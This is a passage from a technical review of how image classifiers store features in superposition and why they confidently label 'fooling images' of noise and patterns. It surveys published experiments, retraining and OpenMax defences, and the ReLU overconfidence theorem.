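In the three-direction example, this is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The trained features clustered at a few such fractions, including 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs and 2/5 for pentagons. The researchers suspected that this neat geometry was at least partly specific to their toy model.

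Which features share a dimension is probably more relevant to image classifiers. Where possible, the networks gave perpendicular directions to features that always occurred together, and opposite directions to features that never did. In a classifier, this would keep fur from interfering with eyes and ears but let it share a dimension with something seldom seen in the same picture. This may be part of why polysemantic neurons respond to such unrelated things.

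Elhage and colleagues also put a ReLU on the hidden layer, so that it had neurons in the usual sense. This network had five neurons to store ten features. When features were present at least half the time, every neuron stored one feature. When they were present 5 to 8% of the time, every neuron was polysemantic. At frequencies in between, a single network contained both kinds of neuron. These results come from the best of 1,000 training runs at each setting, so a typical run may be messier. The mixture is compatible with what Bau and colleagues found in AlexNet, where neurons matched human concepts better than random directions did.

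### What compressed sensing proves

Recovering a long list from a few numbers is an older mathematical problem, and compressed sensing is the theory of when it is possible. In general, $m$ numbers can't determine $d$ unknowns if $d$ is larger than $m$, but they often can if only a small number $k$ of the unknowns are nonzero.

In the three-direction example, the activations (0.5, 0.87) fit strengths of 1, 1 and 0 for fur, wheels and feathers, but they also fit 2, 2 and 1, or 3, 3 and 2. A decoder that picks the non-negative strengths with the smallest total correctly gives 1, 1 and 0, whereas the simple ReLU readout gave half the correct strength for fur and wheels. So the number of features a layer can usefully store depends on the decoder, which is why Shi and colleagues organize the theory by type of decoder.

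The strongest guarantees are for decoders that run a search like this for every input. These decoders can recover every combination of $k$ active features exactly with a width proportional to $k \log(d/k)$, a classic result from 2006. The directions must satisfy certain conditions, which suitable random directions do.

The width needed for a single linear map to read every combination of $k$ features to a fixed accuracy grows almost as fast as $k^2$. Doubling the number of simultaneously active features therefore requires about four times the width, compared with roughly twice for the search. With $k$ fixed, the width grows only with the logarithm of $d$, so the number of features that a linear map can read is exponential in the width, as long as few are active at once.

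The next layer of a neural network instead applies weights and then a ReLU. Shi and colleagues give no general width guarantee for this kind of decoder, because the result depends on the inputs. The toy networks show that it can work well on sparse, non-negative features, but this is weaker evidence than a theorem for the case that matters most in a real classifier.

Storing features is also easier than computing new ones from them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, such as checking which of many chosen pairs of features are both present. A layer of $m$ neurons can store exponentially many such answers if few are true at once. But if a network has fixed depth and numerical precision and must be able to learn any task in the family, it can compute at most on the order of $m^2/\log m$ of them.

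### ResNet-18: 1,000 classes in 512 dimensions

ResNet-18, an image classifier, computes its logits for 1,000 ImageNet classes from a last hidden layer of 512 activations. Each class has its own direction in that layer, but at most 512 directions can be mutually perpendicular, so some of the 1,000 must overlap.

They need not overlap much. For $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the largest overlap, ignoring its sign, is at least

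$$\sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}.$$

With $d$ = 1,000 and $m$ = 512, this is 0.031, which corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees. A trained network may have much larger overlaps because some classes share features, not because the layer is crowded. Two breeds of dog, for example, call for nearly the same visual features, so their class directions would probably be close together even if the layer had dimensions to spare.

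Classification is also easier than recovering every feature, because the correct class only needs the highest logit. In principle, two dimensions are enough. If 1,000 class directions were evenly spaced around a circle, an image whose activations pointed exactly along one of them would give that class the highest logit. But for activations of length 1, that logit would exceed those of the two neighbouring classes by only 0.00002, and a margin of 5 would require a length of about 250,000. Extra dimensions let the classifier separate the classes by a useful margin.

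The 1,000 class directions also don't show how many features the 512 activations store. All the logits could depend on a few hundred features, such as fur and wheels, whose directions are perpendicular to each other, or on several thousand whose directions overlap. A researcher can read the class directions from the weights but has to estimate the feature directions.

### What is assumed about trained networks

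The recovery theorems take the feature directions as given or let the mathematician choose them. To apply the theory to a hidden layer, researchers must assume that its features are linear, that each has a single direction, and that few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their toy networks' behaviour would carry over to real ones. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) started from both the linear and the superposition hypotheses when they used sparse autoencoders to look for features in a large language model. A good reconstruction of the activations doesn't prove these assumptions, because different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations.

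Some of the quantitative evidence comes from how a language model's loss falls as the model gets wider. In a toy model by Liu and colleagues with strong superposition, the loss was proportional to $1/m$, where $m$ is the width. When they fitted the same kind of curve to openly available language models, they got an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. Shi and colleagues caution that this analysis treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as one feature and examines only the output layer. The result is encouraging for the theory, but it provides little evidence about hidden layers, and even less about those of image classifiers.

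If hidden layers do use superposition, it also makes their weights harder to interpret. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study the apparent connections that overlap creates between features. They consider these connections a central obstacle to moving from explaining one output to explaining the network in general.

### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

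Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but they can also occur without it. In the toy layer for fur and wheels, the first neuron responded to both features even though their directions were perpendicular and each could have had its own neuron. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition as overlapping feature directions from which a decoder can still recover the features, regardless of what individual neurons respond to.

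Lecomte and colleagues found that training can produce neurons that each represent several features even when a network has at least as many neurons as features. By chance, the random starting weights can link several features to the same neuron. If the training also includes noise or a penalty that favours few active neurons, those features may stay linked to that neuron. Shi and colleagues report that this mechanism works in simplified settings and that Lecomte and colleagues also observed it in trained models.

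Features could often share a neuron by chance. If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 100 neurons, about 26 neurons would have two or more features. Real training isn't that random, but the example shows that features can share neurons even when there are enough for each feature to have its own.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that some neurons in language models seem to respond to several concepts because the inputs contain the same word in different senses, which inflates measures of superposition. Image classifiers don't have this problem because they don't take words as input.

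Zimmermann and colleagues found that neurons in larger vision models were no easier to interpret. This could mean that larger networks learn more features and still have too few neurons to give each its own, or that features still end up sharing neurons by chance. Recovering more features from a layer than it has neurons would be a more decisive test. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much each cause contributes to the polysemantic neurons of a trained model.

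### Features that are not single directions

The linear representation hypothesis also has apparent exceptions. Engels and colleagues found that language models represent days of the week and months of the year as circles in two-dimensional planes. A single direction can't capture such a feature. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the direction for Monday gives a readout of 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so the readout doesn't distinguish those two days. When Engels and colleagues replaced the activations in these planes with those from other inputs, the models' answers on two tasks changed, so the models were evidently using the circles.

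Their interpretation is still disputed, because several correlated one-dimensional features can also form a circle when a layer compresses them. In another study of language models, Gurnee and colleagues found a curved representation in a counting task. Both examples come from text, but an image classifier could plausibly represent edge orientation in a similar way, since orientation also returns to its starting point.

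In a review of open problems in interpretability, Sharkey and colleagues distinguish the strong claim that every concept has a linear representation from the weak claim that some do. The exceptions count against the strong claim, but superposition depends only on the weak one, because only the features that share a layer must be represented linearly.

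## Experiments that build confidently classified images from noise

Superposition could explain how a layer stores its features, but not which features a particular classifier has learned. One way to look for those features is to start from noise or a simple pattern, search for an image that the classifier labels with high confidence, and examine what it contains. Nguyen and colleagues did this in 2014 and presented the work at a computer vision conference in 2015. They had hoped for recognizable pictures, but most of the results looked like static or abstract patterns. The researchers called these "fooling images".

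### The evolutionary search

The experiments used two trained networks. One was a version of AlexNet that mislabelled 42.6% of ImageNet test photographs. The other was LeNet, a small convolutional network that mislabelled 0.94% of MNIST digits.

The search was an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites. It keeps an archive with one place for each class, which holds the image that has scored the highest confidence for that class so far. It then repeats four steps:

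1. Pick an image from the archive at random.
2. Copy it and make random changes to the copy.
3. Run the copy through the classifier to get its confidence for every class.
4. For each class where the copy scores higher than the archived image, put the copy in that place.

Suppose an altered copy of the best "starfish" image scores 0.10 for "starfish" and 0.30 for "goldfish", and the best "goldfish" image scores 0.22. The copy doesn't replace the starfish image, but it becomes the new goldfish image, and later copies can build on it. The search needs only the classifier's outputs, so it would work on a network whose weights are secret. Nguyen and colleagues report that evolving images for one class at a time gave the same results more slowly.

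### Static and patterns

The random changes in step 2 apply to an image's encoding, so the images the search finds depend on which encoding it uses. Nguyen and colleagues used two encodings.

The direct encoding is a list of pixel values. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 values, and an ImageNet image has 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 (hue, saturation and brightness for each pixel). All values start as random noise. At first, each value has a 10% chance of changing each time an image is copied, and this rate halves every 1,000 generations. The values change independently, so the images still look like random noise.

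The indirect encoding is a compositional pattern-producing network, the same kind of network that produced the Picbreeder skull. Evolution changes the network rather than the pixels directly, so a single change can affect the whole image. If the horizontal coordinate passes through a bell-shaped function, the image becomes symmetric from left to right. If the vertical coordinate passes through a sine wave, the pattern repeats from top to bottom. The networks start with no hidden neurons and gain them over time, so simple patterns appear first.

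This encoding can produce recognizable pictures. AlexNet's top label for a Picbreeder image was often related to the name its breeder had given it. So if evolution guided by AlexNet's confidence produced something unrecognizable, the encoding wasn't the cause.

### Confidence on MNIST and ImageNet

On MNIST, both encodings very quickly produced confidently classified images, none of which looked like handwriting. With static, every run produced images for all ten digits at 99.99% confidence or more in under 50 generations. By 200 generations, the median confidence was 99.99% for both static and patterns.

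Nguyen and colleagues suspected that LeNet was easy to fool because MNIST is small enough for a network to overfit, so they next tested AlexNet, which was trained on 1.3 million photographs. They averaged AlexNet's confidence over ten versions of each image, cropped from different places and mirrored, so that a pattern that worked in only one exact position wouldn't succeed. Static was much less effective against AlexNet than against LeNet. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, though 45 classes reached 99% or more.

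Patterned images reached a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, and many scored above 99.99%. AlexNet's median confidence on real test photographs was 60.3%, according to the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. The median was 86.7% for photographs it labelled correctly and 33.7% for those it got wrong. A typical patterned image therefore scored about as high as a typical correctly labelled photograph, so no confidence threshold could reject most of the patterned images without also rejecting many correct answers.

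Patterned images did worst on the dog and cat classes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may have overfitted less on these classes because ImageNet has many more pictures of dogs and cats than of most other things. Alternatively, the search may have struggled to raise one breed's score without also raising the scores of similar breeds. The second explanation is plausible because, under softmax, an image that raises the logits of 100 breeds equally can't give any of them more than 1%. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, which suggest different remedies (more pictures or more classes).

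### Repetitions on later networks

These figures are for AlexNet, a 2012 network. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated both searches on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They first used the original settings, which amount to 2,000 attempts per class for patterns and 8,000 for static, and then allowed 50,000 per class for both. The table gives the median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, in per cent. The last column is for their own simpler method, also with 50,000 attempts.

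| Network | Patterns, original | Patterns, longer | Static, original | Static, longer | Sparse pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81 | 99.15 | 25.89 | 99.91 | 96.85 |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62 | 81.82 | 28.67 | 79.51 | 98.02 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48 | 92.41 | 95.08 | 99.49 | 99.61 |

The AlexNet results under the original settings are close to the 2014 figures. With about six times as many attempts, however, the median confidence for static on AlexNet rose from 25.89% to 99.91%. So the low median in 2014 came from stopping the search too early and isn't evidence that a large training set protects a network from static. The shrinking mutation rate may have contributed. At the stated rate, an average mutation would change about 20,000 values in an ImageNet image at the start but only about one after 14,000 generations.

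Better classifiers weren't reliably harder to fool. ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool with evolved images, but ViT-B/16, the most recent design of the three, was by far the easiest to fool with static. Three networks are too few to say whether the transformer design is responsible. Even ViT-B/16 dates from 2020, so none of the three is a current model.

The sparse-pixel method starts from a black image. It sets one colour channel of one random pixel to a random value, keeps the change if the confidence for the target class rises, and repeats. The final images were almost entirely black, with 1.25% to 3.62% of pixels changed. On AlexNet the mean confidence was only 75.42%, so the method did badly on a fair number of classes, though these failures aren't apparent from the medians.

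Fooling images also exist for networks without a fixed list of labels. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023), Freiberger, Kun and colleagues looked for a single image that CLIP would match to ten captions, each giving the title and artist of a famous artwork. CLIP scores a match by the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the caption's. The real artworks scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own captions. An unrecognizable image, built by gradient steps that always raised the lowest of the ten scores, scored 0.54 or 0.55 with every caption.

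A search engine that ranks pictures by this score would therefore put the same meaningless image first for all ten artworks. This failure differs somewhat from labeling an image with 99% confidence, because if CLIP had to choose among the ten captions for that image, their near-equal scores would split the probability almost evenly. Freiberger and colleagues link the failure to a known gap between CLIP's picture vectors and its caption vectors. Because of this gap, even well-matched pairs score only about 0.3, so an unnatural image can score higher.

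### Gradient ascent and the effect of penalties

Nguyen and colleagues also made fooling images by gradient ascent on the softmax output instead of by evolution. They started from the average of the ImageNet images plus faint random noise, and followed the gradient until AlexNet's confidence reached 99.99%. The images they show, for 20 classes, are mostly unrecognizable and look different from both the static and the patterns that evolution produced.

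Adding penalties made the images clearer but lowered the confidence. When every step also moved the image 1% closer to the average picture, parts of some objects became visible, and the average confidence was 98.6%. More blurring at each step made the images for some classes clearer still, but many never reached 99% confidence.

*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a later survey of such methods, shows how much the picture depends on these choices. It compares images that different methods made for the "bell pepper" output of one AlexNet-style network. Plain gradient ascent gives fine-grained noise. Adding penalties on harsh or noisy pixels gives pieces of shiny green pepper all over the image. The most realistic pictures come from using a second network, a generator trained to produce images that look like ImageNet photographs. The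 search then adjusts the generator's input instead of the pixels, so it can only reach images that the generator can produce.

All of these images strongly activate the same output neuron. The noise shows that the neuron can activate strongly without a pepper in the image, but not that the classifier has learned nothing about peppers. The generator's picture doesn't show that the classifier has learned what a whole pepper looks like, because the generator also learned from photographs and may have supplied the coherent shape itself.

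### What the images suggest about learned features

The patterned images share features with the classes they were evolved to match. The one for "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, the one for "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the one for "remote control" has a grid of buttons. On MNIST, across about 50 separate runs, images for the digit 1 tended to have vertical bars, and images for 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that evolution only had to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, and could leave out the rest of the object.

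This is plausible, but people judged the resemblance by eye, and mostly after they had learned the label. Nobody removed the orange from the starfish image to see whether the confidence fell. "Unrecognizable" is also a loose category. A chain-link fence is nearly all repeating pattern, so an image of a repeating pattern can look like one. Some of the other images, including the bagel and the computer keyboard, also look like their class once the viewer knows the label.

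The softmax objective also makes it harder to infer from these images what the network has learned. A feature that two classes share raises both logits and leaves the gap between them unchanged, so the search gains little from adding it. The survey gives the example of the hartebeest, an African antelope that looks like an impala. An image that maximizes the hartebeest logit is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, so a search for high softmax confidence has to find features that distinguish the two. That search would produce isolated distinguishing parts even if the network had learned what the whole animal looks like, so the missing body in a fooling image isn't evidence that the network lacks a feature for it.

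Many of the patterned images repeat the same element. To test whether this was only an effect of the encoding, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand. In many images the confidence fell, so the extra copies had been adding to it. The researchers argue that a network that had properly learned global structure would give a lower score to an image with endless buttons or many pairs of fox ears, since photographs rarely contain such things. They suggest that these networks tend to learn low-level and middle-level features instead of the overall structure of objects.

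The falls in confidence were small, however, and it's hard to say how much they show. Near 100%, a small fall could hide a large effect. With two classes, for example, a fall from 99.99% to 99% looks trivial but halves the gap between the logits, from 9.2 to 4.6. A small fall also shows that the label stayed the same without the extra copies, so most of these images didn't need the repetition to fool the network.

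Repetition may raise the score because a convolutional network reuses its weights across the picture. Ten copies of a button can trigger the same detector in ten places, and later layers can add up the responses. Training does little to discourage this, because the training set contains almost no pictures of forty buttons labeled "not a remote control". The lack of a penalty for extra parts is evidence that the network's score depends only loosely on an object's overall layout, but it is weaker evidence that the network has learned nothing about layout.

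In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and the same two colleagues treat their earlier conclusion as an open question. They ask whether the network ever learned the whole pepper or only its discriminative parts, and note that the scattered pieces might come from the optimization. When a search changes pixels separately, adding another local piece is easier than arranging one coherent object.

The sparse-pixel images are hard for any account based on visible parts to explain. It is hard to find stitching or buttons in a black image with a few per cent of its pixels lit, but ResNet-50's median confidence in such images was 98.02%. The patterned images show that some parts people can name are enough for a label, and the dots and static show that patterns with no name can also be enough. A pattern-producing network naturally draws smooth shapes and repeated elements, so the encoding probably determined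 which kind of cue the 2014 search would find.

Different runs also produced different images for the same class. Within one run, related classes got similar images because the images often shared an ancestor. One design scored well for three kinds of lizard, and another for three small fluffy dogs. A second run produced other designs for the same six classes. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has learned several discriminative features per class, each of which evolution can exploit. The results show at least that more than one pattern can produce a high score for each of these classes. They are weaker evidence of different features, because two images that look nothing alike to a person could trigger the same internal feature. The amount of variety also depends on the search method. Gradient ascent from different random starts often ends in similar pictures, as the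 2019 survey points out.

### Whether the images fool other networks

If fooling images exploit features that any network would learn from the same photographs, they should also fool networks that weren't used to evolve them. Nguyen and colleagues first tested this with pairs of networks that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. They evolved patterned images on each network and ran them through the other.

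| Result on the second network | ImageNet | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 64.4% | 46.0% |
| Same label, with at least 99% confidence on both | 6.1% | 27.3% |
| Lower confidence than on the first network, among images with the same label | 96.6% | 92.2% |

With 1,000 possible labels, agreement on 64.4% of the images is far beyond chance, so the two networks must have learned similar responses to at least some of the patterns. But near-certainty rarely transferred, and even when the second network gave the same label, it was nearly always less confident. The 6.1% figure probably understates transfer somewhat. If these images were like those in the main experiment, where median confidence was 88.11%, more than half scored below 99% even on the network they were made for and could not have counted toward the 6.1%.

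Networks with different designs agreed less often. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet gave the same label as AlexNet to 17.3% of the images evolved on AlexNet. These rates are roughly 200 times what chance would produce with 1,000 labels, so the networks share some features that come from the data rather than the design. The labels of the remaining images, about four in five, depended on details of the network on which they evolved.

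This mixture is partly a product of the evolutionary search, which keeps any feature that raises the score on the network being used, whether or not other networks share that feature. To test a possible defence, Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to raise the average confidence of three networks: AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. After 4,000 generations, the median was 65.2%, and 231 of the 1,000 classes had an image with an average of 90% or more.

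If three confidences average 90%, each must be at least 70%, because the other two can't exceed 100%. Each of those 231 images therefore fooled all three networks. Patterns that work across designs evidently exist for many classes, and a search can find them when it selects for them. The ensemble is a lenient test because two of its networks are nearly the same, but the third, GoogLeNet, is different and was also fooled.

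*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) starts from real pictures instead of noise. It takes a picture that a network labels correctly and degrades it until it looks like coloured noise, using the gradient to keep the label unchanged. The original network assigned the same label with almost 100% confidence throughout. A second network of a different design also assigned that label to about 97% of the degraded images from MNIST, 36% from CIFAR-10 and 10% from ImageNet.

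Borji sees a trend in which altered images keep structure that any network would use when the data is simple, but become specific to one network when the data is complex. The ImageNet figure is consistent with the weak transfer between AlexNet and GoogLeNet. The trend is less certain, because the three experiments differ in their networks and in the size of the change as well as in the complexity of the pictures. Images that begin as a real digit may keep traces of it, which images evolved from nothing don't have. That could be why MNIST transfer is much higher here than the 46% for evolved patterns.

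### Retraining and other attempted cures

An obvious remedy is to train the network on the images that fool it. Nguyen and colleagues added an eleventh class for fooling images to the MNIST training set, put 6,000 patterned images in it, and trained a new network on the enlarged set. They then evolved new images to fool this network, added 1,000 of them to the eleventh class, and trained another network, repeating these steps until they had 15 networks.

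Retraining the networks on fooling images did not stop new images from fooling them. Median confidence in the new images fell to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but rose again each time. It was 99.15% for the fifteenth, when fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. Accuracy on real digits hardly changed. Each network learned to recognize the earlier fooling images, but the evolutionary algorithm still produced new ones, perhaps because real pictures occupy so little of the input space.

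On ImageNet, one round of retraining with an added class of patterned images cut the median confidence that newly evolved images could reach from 88.1% to 11.7%. This 1,001st class had 9,000 images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class. The error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. When the added class was only as large as an ordinary one, retraining didn't prevent the network from being fooled.

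To find out what the retrained network had learned, Nguyen and colleagues showed it 70 recognizable images that people had bred on Picbreeder. It had never seen images like these, yet it put 45 of them (64%) in the fooling class. So it had learned to detect the style of pattern-producing networks, whether or not the picture showed an object. That explains why it was now harder to fool with images evolved using the same encoding. It also suggests that retraining might not protect against images from another source, and the researchers tested it only against patterned ones. They think retraining failed on MNIST because evolved patterns are harder to tell from pen strokes than from photographs.

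Gupta and colleagues got weaker results when they retrained only the final layer, using 10,000 fooling images, and left the hidden features unchanged. For patterned images, median confidence fell slightly on AlexNet (from 90.81% to 83.97%) and ViT-B/16 (from 79.48% to 75.42%), but rose on ResNet-50 (from 51.62% to 60.05%). The only clear success was with static on ResNet-50, where median confidence fell from 79.51% to 2.60%. But ResNet-50 remained vulnerable to the sparse-pixel method. After the network was retrained on that method's images, the method still reached 99.72% confidence, with three times as many attempts. Because the hidden layers never changed, these results don't show whether full retraining would protect a modern network.

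Another approach checks whether the network's logits look normal, without retraining the network. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) replaced softmax with a function called OpenMax. For each class, it stores the average list of logits over the training photographs that the network labelled correctly. For a new image, OpenMax measures how far the logits are from the averages for the highest-scoring classes. The greater the distance, the more of those classes' scores it moves to an additional output, "unknown".

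The method works because fooling images often leave out the features that a class shares with similar classes. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for great white sharks, other large fish and whales, which share visual features with it. A fooling image for "hammerhead" often raises that one logit and leaves the logits for related classes unusually low. This is some of the better evidence for the idea that the search finds whatever separates a class from its neighbours, since it comes from the network's outputs and not from people looking for features such as starfish colours in the images.

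OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best confidence threshold in a test on 50,000 ordinary photographs, 15,000 photographs of unfamiliar classes and 15,000 of Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images. The searches that produced those fooling images did not target OpenMax. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, built images to imitate the class averages that OpenMax stores and found it about as vulnerable as softmax.

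Borji found the same pattern with the degraded pictures. Detectors based on confidence caught none of them, but a detector that compared the network's internal features with those of normal pictures caught all of them. Once the search took that detector into account, the images evaded it and kept their labels. Adversarial training, which makes a network resist small changes to photographs, didn't reduce the search's success rate either.

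## Why a classifier can be certain about images unlike its training data

Nguyen and colleagues trace fooling images mainly to how a discriminative model divides all of image space among its classes. The region for "starfish" may be much larger than the area starfish photographs occupy. An image can lie inside this region, far from the boundary with any other class, and still look nothing like the starfish in the training set.

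The researchers called this their leading hypothesis but didn't measure any regions. For it to be correct, confidence has to stay high far from the training images, and the confident regions have to be large, or at least easy for a search to reach.

### How distance becomes certainty

Suppose a classifier has two classes and each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels. The logits are equal at the boundary between the classes, and the gap between them grows in proportion to the distance from that boundary. If the gap grows by 2 for each unit of distance, softmax gives the winning class 88% at one unit, 98.2% at two and 99.995% at five. If all the training photographs of that class lie within three units of the boundary, an image at five units is unlike any of them but gets a higher confidence than they do.

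With more classes, high confidence requires a slightly larger gap between the top logit and the others. With 1,000 classes and all other logits at 0, a top logit of 5 gives a confidence of 12.9%, a top logit of 10 gives 95.7%, and 20 gives 99.9998%. Training lowers the loss on the training images but does not directly limit the logits for other images.

### A theorem about ReLU networks

A deep network isn't a single weighted sum, so the gap could shrink again farther out. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in a ReLU network it eventually grows without limit in almost every direction. If $z_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$ for input $x$, then for almost every $x$ there is a class $k$ with

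$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{e^{z_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{z_r(\alpha x)}} = 1.$$

In other words, multiplying all the pixel values by a large enough number brings the confidence as close to 100% as one likes.

The proof relies on the way ReLU works. As long as the same neurons stay at zero, every logit is just a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The network therefore splits input space into a finite number of regions with a different set of weighted sums in each. These regions are convex, which means that a straight line can't leave one and come back to it later. As $\alpha$ grows, the input $\alpha x$ moves along a straight line, so it can cross only finitely many regions and must eventually stay in one for good. In that last region,

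$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha s_k + a_k,$$

where $s_k$ and $a_k$ no longer change. The class with the largest $s_k$ must win in the end, because its lead over every other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$.

For example, let class A have $s$ = 0.3 and $a$ = 0, and class B have $s$ = 0.1 and $a$ = 4. At $\alpha$ = 10, the logits are 3 for A and 5 for B, so B has a probability of 88%. At $\alpha$ = 50, they are 15 and 9, and A has a probability of 99.8%. By $\alpha$ = 100, A's probability is 99.99999%. The argument fails only if two classes tie for the largest $s$. Hein and colleagues assume that no two classes have identical weights in any region. Under that assumption, exact ties occur only for a negligible set of inputs.

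Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to soften overconfident outputs, doesn't help, because the input then only needs to be scaled up further. But softmax alone isn't to blame. Hein and colleagues also analysed an older kind of network, the radial basis function network, whose logits have the form

$$z_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2},$$

where the $x_l$ are the training images. Far from all of them every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and softmax gives each of ten classes about 10%. The certainty comes from combining softmax with logits that keep growing.

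### Noise within the range of real pixels

The theorem concerns inputs whose values can grow without limit, but pixel values have a maximum. If pixels range from 0 to 1, multiplying an image by 50 usually pushes values above 1, so the result is no longer a valid image. Hein and colleagues pointed out this limitation and measured how much it matters.

Researchers scaled up random noise until ordinary networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and 28.1 for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They then cut every value above 1 back to 1 to make the results valid images again. On each network, at least 98.7% of these images still got more than 95% confidence. With a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values end up at the maximum, so these are very bright images rather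 than ordinary static.

Noise that stays within the valid range from the start gets lower confidence. The table gives the average confidence in per cent. The noise consists of slightly blurred random or shuffled pixels. The "searched" noise is the same noise after gradient ascent on the confidence, which could change each pixel value by up to 0.3. The last column is for networks that Hein and colleagues trained to be uncertain about noise.

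| Training data | Real test images | Noise | Searched noise | Searched noise, special training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1 | 46.3 | 100.0 | 16.2 |
| SVHN | 98.0 | 72.0 | 100.0 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 11.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1 | 61.4 | 100.0 | 1.3 |

The ordinary networks were less confident about noise than about real test images, but 82.5% confidence is still far too high for an image that contains no object. Every search also found an image close to the noise that the networks classified with near-certainty.

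The special training used noise for half of each batch and penalized high confidence on it. This brought the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on plain noise to the ideal 10%, but a search could still raise it to 98.5%. To get the results in the last column, Hein and colleagues also ran the search during training and penalized high confidence on the worst image it found near each noise image. The error rate on real images hardly changed. The improvement didn't extend to all unfamiliar images, since the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, which show other kinds of objects, was 76.4% with or without the special training.

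The theorem also can't be the full explanation, because it doesn't cover vision transformers. ViT-B/16 uses a smooth function instead of ReLU and rescales its activations before the output layer, so its logits can't grow without limit. But when Gupta and colleagues evolved static to fool three networks, using the original settings, ViT-B/16 was the easiest to fool. High confidence requires a gap of only 10 or 20 between the top logit and the others, which an image can produce within the normal range of pixel values.

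### Perceptual manifolds

The other half of the hypothesis is about how much of image space gets a confident label. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied this in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They used a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class, their term for all images that the network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence.

They drew samples from this set by starting with uniform noise, in which every pixel value is random and independent. They then used gradient ascent to raise the classifier's confidence in the class, clipping pixel values to the valid range after each step, and stopped once the confidence passed 90%. They generated up to a million samples per class this way.

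To measure how widely the samples spread, they used the participation ratio. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions (the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix), it is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

The participation ratio is $n$ if the samples vary equally in $n$ directions and not at all in the others. Unequal variances lower it, so *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer lower bound on the number of directions with any variance. For example, samples with a variance of 100 in one direction and a variance of 1 in each of 99 others vary in 100 directions, but their participation ratio is only 3.9.

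For a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for each class, compared with about 10 for the natural images of a class. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with the confidence threshold lowered to 80%, the ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images.

CLIP gave similar results. It has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues collected images whose similarity to a caption was at least 0.6, about twice the usual value for a matching photograph. For "a photo of a bedroom", the ratio was over 135,000. The caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" gave practically the same result, although no photograph matches it. All the samples looked like noise.

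Salvatore and colleagues conclude that machine and human perception are "exponentially misaligned". Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so they argue that a network confidently assigns to a class exponentially many images that people wouldn't put there. They also propose that this causes adversarial examples, because if the images that a network confidently labels "cat" fill nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog must be close to one of them.

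### What the samples inherit from the noise

The samples' spread may reflect their starting points rather than the shape of the set they reach. They began as independent noise, which is already spread equally in all 3,072 directions, and they will keep that spread if gradient ascent moves each image only slightly.

Pure noise generated without any classifier would have about the same participation ratio as the samples in the study. For $N$ samples of such noise with $D$ values each, the expected ratio is approximately $D/(1 + D/N)$. With a million samples at CIFAR-10 size, this is about 3,063, almost exactly what Salvatore and colleagues found for the standard network. At ImageNet size, it is about 130,800, in the same range as the figures for ResNet-50 and CLIP.

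A sheet of ruled paper shows how misleading the ratio can be. If you pick random spots on the sheet and move each one straight to the nearest line, the spots are still spread across the sheet in both directions, so their participation ratio is about 2, like the sheet's. But the lines are one-dimensional, and the ink may cover only 1% of the paper.

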